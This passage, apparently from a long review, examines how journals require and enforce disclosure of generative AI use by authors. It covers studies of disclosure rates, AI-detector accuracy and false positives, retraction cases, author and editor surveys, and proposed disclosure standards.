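Of the 3,585 journals with a policy, all but 29 allowed AI and required disclosure, so most of the policies were never meant to restrain AI use. Authors who followed them perfectly could use as much AI as authors elsewhere. Similar levels of use are therefore what one would expect, although Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) took them as a sign that authors ignore disclosure requirements. The 27 journals that prohibited AI would be a better test of whether policies restrain AI use, but they are too few for a reliable comparison.

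He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, only which journals had one in January and October 2025. A journal that wrote its first policy in December 2024 would count as having one throughout 2023 and 2024, although its authors had no rule to follow when they wrote those papers. This makes the two groups look more alike than they would if He and Bu had compared papers written before and after each policy. Publication delays make the problem worse, and He and Bu acknowledge that the effects of recent policies may not have reached the data yet.

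Even with exact dates, a comparison between journals might show little difference. Authors often write a paper before they know which journal will accept it, and a rejected manuscript goes to another journal with different rules. By 2025 most researchers had probably also submitted to some journal that required disclosure. Authors who publish in a journal without a policy are therefore not a control group unaffected by policies.

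He and Bu also couldn't distinguish language editing from content generation. Liang and colleagues found that asking an LLM only to proofread abstracts raised their estimate by about one percentage point, so small corrections have little effect on it. But the method can't distinguish an author's own paragraph rewritten by an LLM from one the LLM wrote from an outline. If a policy might have persuaded authors to use LLMs for editing instead of generating whole sections, the estimate could still stay the same or even rise.

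Testing the claim about transparency requires comparing disclosure rates in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu's data allow a rough comparison. Two-thirds of the 76 papers with a disclosure appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one, so disclosures don't seem to be concentrated in journals that ask for them. This is weak evidence, because there are only 76 papers and the journals with a policy may have published more or less than 70% of the sampled papers.

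The medical education study had a similar result. In Ans and colleagues' counts for each journal, 49 of about 1,900 articles (2.6%) in journals with AI guidance had a disclosure statement, compared with 2 of 95 (2.1%) in journals without it. The second group has so few articles that the study could have missed a substantial difference in rates. Seven journals with guidance had no disclosures.

Having a policy may do little by itself, but how a journal requests disclosure seems to matter. In Cokyasar's sample, 7.0% of Elsevier's 2025 articles disclosed AI writing help, compared with 2.2% at MDPI and 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript and provides a template that authors can copy. Mohapatra and Pruthi found much higher rates at two computing conferences, 40% at EMNLP and 64% at ICLR, which also gave authors a checklist or suggested a separate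 section. Publishers also have different thresholds for disclosure, and their authors may use AI at different rates, which could explain some of the variation.

He and Bu's discussion is more cautious than their title. They suggest that the rising disclosure rate may mean policies are encouraging some researchers to declare their AI use. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that He and Bu don't establish this, and that disclosure could have risen simply because more authors used AI. Yi Bu told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that researchers are "voting with their keyboards" and that current policies are not a strong enough guide.

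A better study would record when each journal changed its rules and compare disclosures in the months before and after, alongside journals that made no change. The JAMA and BMJ studies can't make this comparison because they began when the mandatory questions did. Researchers could make it at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, which has a new requirement for a statement in every paper, and check whether the extra statements describe AI use or only state that there was none.

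## What happens when AI use goes undeclared?

Editors probably never notice most undeclared AI use. When they do notice it, they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on and how much the omission matters. They have little formal guidance on how to investigate, and what they can prove varies a lot from case to case.

### Signs that prompt a query

The clearest sign of undeclared AI use is text meant for the chatbot's user. Liang and colleagues mention published papers that contain "regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. *From Detection to Disclosure* (Zhou and Soulière, 2025) gives "As my knowledge cutoff" as another example. Such phrases are strong evidence that someone pasted in a chatbot's output without reading it carefully, but anyone who rereads the text can delete them.

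An invented reference is also strong evidence of a problem, because an editor can confirm that the cited study doesn't exist without knowing who or what invented it. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* went further and wrote to tell the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation to her work. Invented references may become a less useful sign as AI tools improve. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) on November 28 suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", although JAMA's editors had reported a rise in them that August.

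Some editors look at the author instead of the text. In COPE's *How to exclude AI-generated articles*, an editorial office asks whether it should give special attention to uninvited submissions from sole authors with no publications or institutional email address. A retired doctor writing up an unusual case fits that description as well as someone submitting generated articles does.

Editors also receive scores from AI text detectors, sometimes without asking for them. Talbot (2025), in *Ethics Clinic*, reports a case presented by Paul Graham Fisher, a COPE Council member and editor of *The Journal of Pediatrics*. A reviewer had uploaded a manuscript to a public AI checker without the journal's permission, and the checker rated it 75% to 82% AI-generated. The journal then had to deal with both the accusation against the authors and the reviewer, who may have breached confidentiality. People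 discussing the case thought the journal might have to tell the authors about the upload.

### From query to outcome

COPE held a Forum discussion on AI in July 2025, where editors were unsure how to handle suspected but undeclared use. Zhou and Soulière wrote the following month that no uniform, formal guidance existed. They recommended treating it like other suspicions that an editor can't prove, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest:

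1. The editor writes to the authors in a neutral tone, says that features of the manuscript are consistent with AI assistance, and asks whether they used any tools. If they did, they update the disclosure statement.
2. The editor makes clear that the aim is transparency and does not reject the manuscript on suspicion alone.
3. If the authors can't resolve the concerns, the editor may reject the manuscript. If there is evidence of research misconduct, the journal can refer the case to the authors' institution or an ethics committee.

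Soulière sits on COPE's Council and Zhou advises COPE, but they offered these steps as their own view.

In Fisher's case, the editor could ask the authors how they prepared the manuscript and avoid presenting the checker's score as a finding. If they had used an LLM to translate their own draft, they could add a statement saying so, and the review would continue. If they could not explain their analysis or produce their data, the editor would have grounds to reject the paper without relying on the checker.

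The outcome also depends on when AI use is flagged. Talbot describes a conference with ACM-published proceedings where a screening tool flagged many papers as more than 30% AI-generated after the organizers had accepted them. The organizers asked ACM to repeat the check with a different detector. They eventually removed some papers and required disclosure statements for others. ACM concluded that it should choose one standard detector, say which one it uses, and run it before acceptance.

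COPE does have formal guidance for published articles, and it issued the third version of its retraction guidelines on September 4, 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends retraction for "any form of misrepresentation." Its examples include "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers.

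Read literally, this could justify retracting a sound clinical trial because an author didn't mention using a chatbot to polish the introduction. But COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". An editor who follows that purpose would retract only if the undeclared use made the findings unreliable or misrepresented where they came from.

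In *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, turns COPE's guidance into an unofficial workflow. The workflow lists undisclosed AI use among the kinds of misrepresentation that lead to retraction, and reserves corrections for small errors that don't affect the conclusions or involve misconduct. Forgetting to declare AI language editing seems closest to a small error, although ICMJE lets editors treat some omissions as misconduct.

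Referral to an institution can affect an author's other papers. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* warns that editors who have found a fraudulent paper cannot assume the author's earlier work is valid, and they may ask the institution to vouch for that work. Such a request makes sense for invented data but would be out of proportion for an undeclared grammar tool.

### What journals gave as their grounds

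In 2024, readers found a chatbot's apology in an article in *Radiology Case Reports*, an Elsevier journal, about the treatment of a four-month-old girl with damaged blood vessels in her liver. The passage, near the end of the article, stated that the writer was an AI language model and had no access to patient-specific data. The journal removed the article, citing the authors' failure to obtain informed consent. It added in its notice that the undeclared AI use had also broken its policy but was not the reason for the removal.

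In early 2025, *Neurosurgical Review*, a Springer Nature journal, retracted more than 100 articles, mostly letters and commentaries, citing strong indications that an LLM had generated the text without proper disclosure. Such indications are not proof, although a pattern across many submissions is better evidence than an odd style in one. In later guidelines, COPE advises journals that retract papers in bulk over organized fraud to offer a new review to authors who may not have been involved.

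Journals also retract articles that disclose AI use. In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review with an AI-generated drawing of a rat, which Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* called "bizarrely endowed". The authors had named the image generator they used. The journal retracted the article within days, citing concerns about the AI-generated figures and stating that the article did not meet its standards of scientific rigor.

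Most suspected cases seem to end without a published notice. Glynn (2024) analyzed 500 examples of suspected undeclared AI use in published papers, found that journals had corrected very few, and argued that publishers must enforce their policies at least where the use is detectable. Outsiders can't see queries and rejections before publication. EASE, in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), strongly recommends that journals monitor whether authors follow their AI policy and regularly report breaches.

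### AACR checks its own submissions

Daniel Evanko and Michael Di Natale of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to analyze submissions to 10 AACR journals from 2021 through 2024. AACR could compare the detector's results with authors' declarations because it holds both the manuscripts and the submission forms. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* describes the results.

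The researchers estimated how often the detector mislabeled human-written text as AI-generated by testing it on manuscripts submitted from January 2021 through September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Hardly any of those authors would have used an LLM, so nearly every flag was a false positive.

| Text | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.22% (40 of 18,467) | 23% (2,749 of 11,959) |
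| Methods sections | 0.07% (13 of 18,303) | 10% (1,209 of 11,875) |
| Reviewer comments | 0.03% (4 of 12,908) | 4.8% (348 of 7,211) |

The increase is far too large for false positives to explain. Evanko and Di Natale don't report how much AI text the detector missed, so the true shares could be higher.

Briefly reported that less than 25% of authors had made the required disclosure. In a further analysis of 7,177 manuscripts from January to June 2025, Pangram flagged 36% of the abstracts, but authors declared AI use in only 9% of all submissions. Even if every declaration came with a flagged abstract, three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts would have had no declaration.

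Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish text that an LLM wrote from text that it translated or edited, so the three-quarters may include authors who used AI only to translate or edit their own text. AACR's journal policy, quoted in Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, requires authors who use AI to produce new text to describe that use in detail in both the cover letter and the manuscript. It treats revising or translating the authors' own text as a separate case. AACR makes a similar distinction for its meetings, where it asks for a sentence of disclosure when AI produces "new text or other material" for an abstract (AACR, 2025). Some of the undeclared flags probably came from uses that AACR regards as less serious.

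Flagged manuscripts were more likely to be rejected before peer review, wherever their authors worked. As with the JAMA Network's figures, this may simply be because weaker manuscripts involve more AI use.

In late 2023, AACR prohibited reviewers from using generative AI, and the number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but those counts give a drop of about 26%. The number soon began rising again, so the ban, which relied on reviewers' honesty, seems to have had a brief effect at most.

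### What a score says about one author

AACR's figures also show why the same detector score is stronger evidence of AI use when AI text is more common. Before ChatGPT, nearly all of the 40 flagged abstracts were false positives. AI text was much more common by 2024, when the same detector flagged 2,749 abstracts. At the same error rate, only about 20 of those would be false positives.

The chance that an AI detector's flag is correct depends on three numbers. Prevalence is the share of manuscripts that contain AI text. Sensitivity is the share of those the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of human-written manuscripts it flags by mistake.

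share of flags that are correct = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts and 12% contain AI text, close to Richard She's figure of 12.4% for 2025 biomedical papers, as reported in NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026). A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would catch 1,080 of the 1,200 manuscripts with AI text, but would also flag 440 of the 8,800 human-written ones. An editor who accused every flagged author would be wrong 29% of the time.

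| Prevalence | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | 1,080 | 440 | 29% |
| 12% | 0.5% | 1,080 | 44 | 4% |
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 180 | 49 | 21% |

When 12% of texts involve AI, 96% of the flags from a good detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% are correct. But a correct flag shows only that the text involved AI, and the editor still needs to know whether the author broke a rule.

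Suppose a quarter of the 1,080 authors declared their use, leaving 810 who didn't. If half of those 810 used AI only in ways the journal exempts, the other 405 broke the disclosure rule. The editor would see 854 flags without a matching declaration, including the 44 false ones, and fewer than half would involve a breach. These proportions are invented, and a detector can't measure the real ones, however accurate it is.

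A detector's result of "80% AI" may describe how much of the text the tool classified as AI-generated or how confident the tool is in its classification. It is easy to mistake for an 80% chance that the author did something wrong.

Two AI detectors may respond to the same features of a person's style, so their agreement is not necessarily independent evidence. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client told her that multiple detectors had flagged a sample she says she wrote entirely herself. Authors in this position can show earlier drafts but may have little other evidence.

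### Better detectors and second-language writers

Early AI detectors wrongly flagged people writing in a second language much more often than native speakers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they misclassified few essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors at the time relied on how predictable the wording was, and people with a smaller English vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

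Some detectors have since improved a lot. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) with the open-source detector RoBERTa on human and AI-generated texts of different lengths and topics. The commercial detectors did better. Pangram's rates of false positives and missed AI text were both near zero, and it was the only detector that could hold false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. It also stayed largely accurate on passages under 50 words and on text altered by "humanizer" tools, which try to disguise AI writing. The other detectors were less reliable under those conditions.

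These results don't carry over to every manuscript. When an author drafts a paper and an LLM revises it, even the correct classification is open to debate. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways of classifying human writing that an AI tool has lightly edited: as AI text, in which case a detector that passes it has missed something, or as human writing with assistance, in which case a detector that flags it has made a false accusation. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little for edited manuscripts unless the vendor says which definition it used. Zhou and Soulière advise editors to treat detector results as "hints, not verdicts", and warn that accuracy can fall after translation or editing.

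AACR's study has some reassuring evidence on bias. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have flagged text, a difference that false positives alone could hardly explain. If half of the manuscripts submitted before ChatGPT came from non-English-speaking countries, and all 40 falsely flagged abstracts were among them, the false positive rate for those authors would still have been about 0.4%, far below the 23% of abstracts flagged in 2024. Most of the difference probably reflects real AI use, much of it likely for translation and language help.

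A detector that is accurate for everyone can still burden second-language writers more than others. If a journal queries every flagged manuscript, it will mostly be asking these writers to explain AI help that it permits. The journal could reduce this burden by asking all its authors the same question about AI use before it runs a detector.

### Should journals punish undeclared editing?

A researcher who has an LLM restructure two paragraphs of a discussion section and forgets to mention it has broken the disclosure rule. So has a researcher who has an LLM invent records for 50 patients and doesn't declare it, but that study would be fraudulent even if the researcher had disclosed the LLM or made up the records by hand.

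Some policies don't make this distinction clearly. JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, defines "AI plagiarism" as taking credit for statements that AI generated, and considers any form of plagiarism unacceptable. That definition could cover a discussion section written by an LLM, but it fits poorly when an LLM only reordered a paragraph, because the author made the statements. COPE's phrase "undisclosed involvement" of AI is broader.

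If the journal permits the AI use, adding the missing disclosure is usually enough. The editor can request it during revision, or the journal can issue a correction if the paper is already published. Retracting a reliable trial over undeclared help with the writing would deprive doctors of useful evidence without showing whether the treatment works.

There is a reasonable case for being stricter, because if nothing happens to authors who stay silent, the rule mainly burdens those who obey it. *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* raises the question of whether journals should simply reject manuscripts with suspected undeclared AI use, and notes that editors have trouble establishing whether authors used it. Because of this difficulty, penalties would fall on authors who left a chatbot's phrase in the text or used AI heavily for translation, while someone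 who generated a whole paper and then rewrote it carefully would probably escape.

A fairer test is how the author answers a direct question. Someone who overlooked a box on a form, or misjudged whether a change was "substantial", can correct the disclosure when the editor asks. Someone who denies using a chatbot after using one has lied to the editor, who also has to trust them about patients and data that nobody else saw. Rejection would then be reasonable, even if the journal would have allowed the original use. The editor would need better evidence of the lie than a detector score.

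### Checking references and data instead

Minge Xie argued at the August 2026 panel that journals can't reliably police AI use and should judge the scholarship on its merits. Checking references is the easiest way to start. Software can search for every item in a reference list, and a person can then look up the ones it doesn't find. If a cited study doesn't exist, that is a definite fault, and the editor doesn't need to know how it got there. Someone who knows the field still has to check whether the real references support the claims they're cited for.

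Data checks take more work but can catch more serious harm. A journal can ask for the patient-level data and analysis code, and have a statistician rerun the main result. For the heart failure study, it might also ask for the ethics approval and the hospital's enrollment log, because an LLM can produce a table of invented patients with consistent numbers. These checks also catch fraud committed without AI. Few journals could run them on every submission, so editors might reserve them for trials that could change treatment and for papers that have raised doubts.

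Checking references and data would still miss some harm. An AI translation can overstate a paper's findings even when both are correct, and the editor would need a disclosure to know which passage to compare with the original. There is even less to check in letters to the editor, which usually have few references and no new data.

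## Why do authors not disclose, and which reforms are proposed?

Most authors who don't disclose AI use probably aren't trying to deceive anyone. In surveys, they mostly say that their use was too small to mention or that they didn't know what to declare, and some worry that disclosure will count against them. Clearer rules would help authors who don't know what to declare but won't persuade those who fear the consequences of disclosing, so the two problems need different remedies.

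### What authors say

Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers worldwide before it announced its new guidelines in September 2026. Heaton reports that 74% were unclear about which AI uses they should disclose, despite strong support for disclosure. Fewer (44%) worried that disclosing would harm how others view their work, and 36% kept records of their AI use during their research. One respondent made their AI use "undetectable as I'm not sure what to disclose".

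Oxford's analysts also sorted the respondents into five types. "Frustrated trailblazers", who were more common among early-career researchers, had gained the most from AI and worried the most about the paperwork of disclosing it. "Carefree casuals", who were more common among researchers later in their careers, were less likely to record their AI use. A reform that adds paperwork would therefore annoy the trailblazers, and the casuals might ignore it.

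The Oxford figures describe attitudes, which may differ from people's reasons for omitting a particular disclosure. A smaller survey, *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, asked about those reasons directly. Of 110 researchers who had used generative AI in their work, 75 said they had not disclosed it. They could choose more than one reason.

| Reason for not disclosing | Share of the 75 |
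|---|---|
| The use seemed too minor | 60% |
| They didn't think it was necessary | 56% |
| They were unsure how or where to disclose | 19% |
| The journal, conference or funder didn't require it | 17% |
| They worried how others would perceive it | 16% |
| They didn't consider it until after publication | 3% |

Fear is much less common here than in the Oxford survey, but the two results are compatible. A researcher can worry about disclosing AI use in general and still not disclose it in a given paper because the chatbot only fixed some sentences. "Too minor" is also a more comfortable answer than "I was afraid", so the survey may understate fear. Six of the 75 had not yet published any AI-assisted work, so they had nothing to disclose.

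A survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues (2025) found similar reasons. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary, researchers may not disclose AI use because they have judged their own use appropriate, or because using AI has come to seem normal. Neither reason exempts an author from disclosure under ICMJE's rule.

### Editors are unsure too

Authors who ask an editor for guidance may not get a clear answer. For *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), Lingard, Driessen and Oswald interviewed 18 journal editors between January and May 2025. Fourteen worked at journals of health professions education, which publish research on training doctors, nurses and other clinicians, and four worked at general medical journals.

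Most of the editors expected authors to name the tool, say what they used it for and accept responsibility for the content. They were less sure when disclosure becomes necessary. All wanted authors to disclose substantial use, but they defined "substantial" differently. One wondered whether journals want to know that an author asked a chatbot to review a draft before submission.

They also differed on how much detail is enough. Some wanted full transparency, while others wanted more detail the more AI affected the content. One editor wouldn't care about the prompt used for a summary abstract but would be interested in the one used for a first draft of the discussion. Several wanted enough information for others to replicate the work. Another dismissed that aim because the same prompt can produce different answers when repeated.

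Nearly half of the editors did not know how their own journal's submission system asked about AI, so they could not tell whether authors had misread the question.

All 18 editors said that their journals did not intend to punish authors for disclosing. But one described a form stating that authors' answers about AI use won't affect the decision, and said that colleagues had still singled out papers for discussion because the authors had used AI. "I think we're talking out of both sides of our mouth," the editor said. This is one person's account, but authors say they fear this kind of treatment.

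### Does disclosure hurt a paper?

The evidence for this fear is mixed. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, mostly outside science, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. An experiment with scientific abstracts was more encouraging.

For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning. They took 150 abstracts written before ChatGPT's release and had an LLM produce two more versions of each, one by editing the original and one by summarizing the full paper. About half of the participants knew which version they were reading. The others had to guess, and did no better than chance. All participants rated the abstracts on several statements about trust, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

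| Version of the abstract | Average trust when readers guessed | Average trust when readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by an LLM | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Generated by an LLM | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increases trust, even in fully generated abstracts. The ratings only partly support this, because trust in the generated abstracts barely changed. Trust in the other two versions rose more, but the significance tests reported with these averages compare each average with zero, not informed readers with those who had to guess. Trust in the human-written abstracts also rose, so readers may simply have preferred being told to having to look for signs of AI, which an ordinary journal article with no disclosure doesn't ask them to do.

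The participants' choices are better evidence about editing. When they saw all three versions of an abstract side by side and knew which was which, they chose the LLM-edited one 55% of the time. Those who had to guess had no significant preference. Knowing that an LLM had edited an abstract didn't put these readers off, but all of them had used LLMs, and a panel of surgeons might react differently.

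The penalty for disclosure probably depends on how much the AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having six AI models review versions of 150 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, changing only the statement about AI use. Compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI, reporting help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any model's ratings. All six models gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analyzed the results and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step.

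Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer made the decisions. For the three models with a significant penalty, the reviewer rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the papers it had previously accepted when the agent's work was disclosed than when it reviewed them again without the disclosure. Medical journals don't make decisions this way, and the researchers tried only one basic wording for each level of AI use. They know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

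The evidence from scientific texts therefore gives authors little reason to expect a lower rating for disclosing language editing. Authors who gave AI much of the research have more reason to fear one. A lower rating for those papers may be fair, since reviewers can't see every error and may reasonably doubt work that people did not do themselves. But it still gives authors a reason to understate what the AI did.

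The preprint *AI Disclosure Without Protection* reports that no organization provides an appeal or complaint process specific to AI disclosure. Authors who think their paper was rejected because they disclosed AI use could use the journal's ordinary appeal process, but they would rarely be able to prove that the disclosure caused the rejection.

### Naming uses and scaling disclosure to risk

The first two reforms address authors who don't know what to declare or who think they used AI too little to need declaring it. STM released its classification of nine AI uses in September 2025. STM's *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* explains that disclosure practices vary widely between disciplines, regions and publication cultures. A shared list lets an author replace "we used ChatGPT to improve the manuscript" with a specific activity, such as refinement or translation.

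Choosing a label takes an author very little time, and labels would help editors compare disclosure statements. But a classification doesn't specify which uses authors must declare, so each journal still has to set that rule. STM's announcement mentions no test of whether different authors would give the same use the same label. A good test case would be a chatbot reordering half the sentences in a paragraph.

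*Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) proposes a rule that scales published disclosure to risk. Authors would report every use of AI to the editor at submission. What appears in the article would depend on the highest of four risk levels that the AI use reached. Grammar and spelling checks might need no published statement, while AI that wrote major parts of the paper or drew conclusions would need a clear description. Readers could ask to see the fuller account given to the editor.

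Under this scheme, an author who had an LLM correct the grammar of a heart failure paper would tell only the editor. If the LLM had also drafted the discussion, the author would have to disclose that in the article. Springer Nature's green, amber and red levels and Mohapatra and Pruthi's template for disclosure by task are based on the same idea.

Aldawsari wants to spare researchers who write in a second language a public statement that adds little for readers. The proposal does this, but it doesn't reduce their paperwork, because they must still report every grammar check at submission. It also doesn't protect them from the judgment of the editor, who decides whether to publish the paper and would see everything they report. The article reports no trial of the proposal.

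### Keeping a record of AI use

A third proposed reform is for authors to keep records of their AI use, which most don't do. Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, argues that readers can learn from a statement that AI was used, but need a record to follow how. For language polishing, he proposes a short record of the tool, the purpose, the stage of the work and how a person checked the result. For analysis, drafting, translation or clinical material, the record would also cover the model, dates, prompts, type of input, what the authors did with the output, and how they protected private information.

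These records need not be public. A psychotherapy researcher who used an LLM to sort themes in interviews could describe the type of prompt without reproducing a patient's words, or keep the full record private. Cwik supplies free templates and documents his own AI use in the same way. He reports, for example, that he used the search tool Elicit on April 24, 2026, and that it extracted data from 253 sources but included only 200 in its final report because of processing limits. Readers can then ask what the other 53 might have added, whereas "We used AI to search the literature" would not have told them that any sources were left out.

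The framework's stated limitations include a lack of empirical evaluation, so nobody knows how long the records take to prepare or whether editors would read them. The records also can't do much about fear of disclosure, because an author who is reluctant to write one sentence about AI is unlikely to volunteer a log.

Some scholars would go further and require authors to submit every prompt and answer with the manuscript. Their best argument is that a transcript might show readers how much of an article a chatbot wrote. One academic's articles carry a note saying that ChatGPT partly generated the text and the author edited it, but readers can't tell from the note whether ChatGPT wrote 1% of an article or nearly all of it.

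Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, reply that the rule would mostly fail to catch dishonest authors, because a person willing to claim credit for a generated paper can also leave out the declaration or doctor the transcript. Honest authors who consult several models over months might have to assemble hundreds or thousands of pages. Reviewers would then have to judge from those pages how much the human contributed, which nobody has trained them to do.

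Earp and colleagues' most original objection to requiring authors to disclose their prompts is that people think differently when others may read them. Song and colleagues studied people who shared chatbot accounts and found that some avoided certain topics, reworded their questions or deleted their histories. The study did not involve scholarly writing, but a researcher might well avoid asking a basic statistical question if a reviewer could see it. Earp and colleagues would require prompts only where they bear on the validity of the research, as when an LLM analyzes data. They also want every paper to include a declaration on AI, even if the authors did not use it.

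Their distinction between prompts that define what a study measured and prompts that only edit its text is useful for medical journals. A reader judging whether a treatment worked can use the first kind, but would learn almost nothing from the fifteen prompts an author used to shorten the introduction.

### A question that every author must answer

Some authors forget to disclose their use of generative AI or put the statement where readers don't see it. To address this, JMIR Publications began asking authors a dedicated question about generative AI in October 2026. Authors answer it when they submit a manuscript and again at every resubmission, in case they used AI for the revisions. The publisher turns the answers into a statement with its own section at the end of the article instead of including the information in the acknowledgments, as it did before.

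Using the answer on the form as the published statement addresses the gap between forms and published articles, which was wide at *JAMA Network Open*, because authors no longer have to remember to disclose the same thing twice. The drawback is that it adds another difference between journals, since ICMJE tells authors to report writing assistance in the acknowledgments and JMIR now tells them not to.

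Answering the question takes little effort, but JMIR's other requirements demand more. It asks authors to submit all the AI conversations they used in preparing the manuscript as an appendix, which is close to the policy that Earp and colleagues oppose. It also asks them to present AI-generated text as a block quotation, text box or figure. That works for a chatbot's answer in a study of chatbots, but it is hard to see how an author could apply it to a paragraph that they and an LLM had rewritten ten times.

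JMIR's change is too recent to have produced useful results. The closest evidence comes from ICLR, which made a section on AI use mandatory for its 2027 conference. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions, and all of them reported some use of AI. In 24, the AI had done research work largely on its own. A year earlier, when authors had to disclose AI use but did not need a separate section, 64% of submissions had a statement.

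The comparison is imperfect because AI use probably grew during that year, and all the sampled papers had the section. Still, many of these authors disclosed AI use when the conference asked everyone. This counts against the argument in *Generative AI in Scientific Research* (2026) that no mandate can produce truthful disclosure while readers mark down the papers that disclose. Asking everyone may also reduce the penalty, because a statement no longer makes a paper stand out. It does less to make the statements clear, and some of the 160 were so vague that the researchers could not tell whether "writing" meant polishing the text or helping with the research.

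### Work on a global standard

Authors would find disclosure easier if every journal asked for the same thing. A group of researchers, librarians and publishing staff is developing a common standard with support from the International Science Council, COPE, STM and the Global Young Academy. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of public consultation. The first ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and the second from July to October. The third, on a draft called the Vancouver Standard, was due in late 2026 and early 2027, so a final version is unlikely before 2027.

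The group set out its proposals for the second round in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026). Authors would disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or how they report it. They would ask whether a reviewer or reader in their field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand how they did the research or assess its reliability. Spell-checking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting would generally be exempt, but many small uses could together require disclosure.

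This test is better than asking authors whether their use was "significant", because it makes them consider what someone else needs to know. It won't remove every doubt, because polishing can change what a sentence claims, and an author who misses the change will think the exemption applies.

For uses above the threshold, the draft lists 18 tasks, from generating ideas to translation. Unlike STM's classification, the list covers the research as well as the writing. Its last category combines "editing or rewriting", so authors would need to add a description for readers to know whether the tool corrected punctuation or replaced most of the sentences.

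The group also asked whether every paper should carry a statement, even if it only says that the authors used no AI above the threshold. Many first-round respondents had suggested this rule, which the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* already applies. It would remind authors who might otherwise forget to disclose. But authors who wrongly think their use was minor could still sign the statement in good faith, and thinking the use was minor was the most common reason for not disclosing in the eating disorder survey.

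The burden will depend on choices the group has yet to make, especially how much authors must say about checking AI output. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Weaver, Perkins and Seghers, 2026), a set of slides for the World Conference on Research Integrity in May 2026, suggests a three-part statement covering what the AI did, what people checked, and what nobody could check. If an LLM extracted diagnoses from 5,000 patient records and a doctor checked 200 of them, the usual assurance that "the authors reviewed the output" would hide that nobody read the other 4,800. With the three-part statement, readers would know this and could ask how many errors the doctor found in the 200.

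The consultation has gathered opinions on the standard, but it can't show whether authors would apply it consistently or disclose more. Even the opinions have been hard to reconcile. In *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines, the devil is in the details*, Jones (2026) links to her report for *Science* on the May conference. A passage quoted beneath her post describes participants showing by where they stood whether they thought authors should disclose AI-generated ideas that they never used. Dozens stood under "strongly disagree" and a few under "strongly agree".

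### Should journals stop asking about routine use?

Some critics think journals should mostly drop disclosure requirements instead of reforming them. The same passage quotes Adya Misra, who thinks readers need to know only that the authors used AI and take responsibility for the work. "The rest seems like a waste of time," she said. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), by Hosseini, Gordijn and Kaebnick, argues against compulsory disclosure of AI help with writing. Hosseini had earlier wanted authors to submit their prompts. According to Earp and colleagues, Hosseini's reasons for changing position included the difficulty of separating human from AI text and the risk of bias against researchers who use LLMs because English is not their first language.

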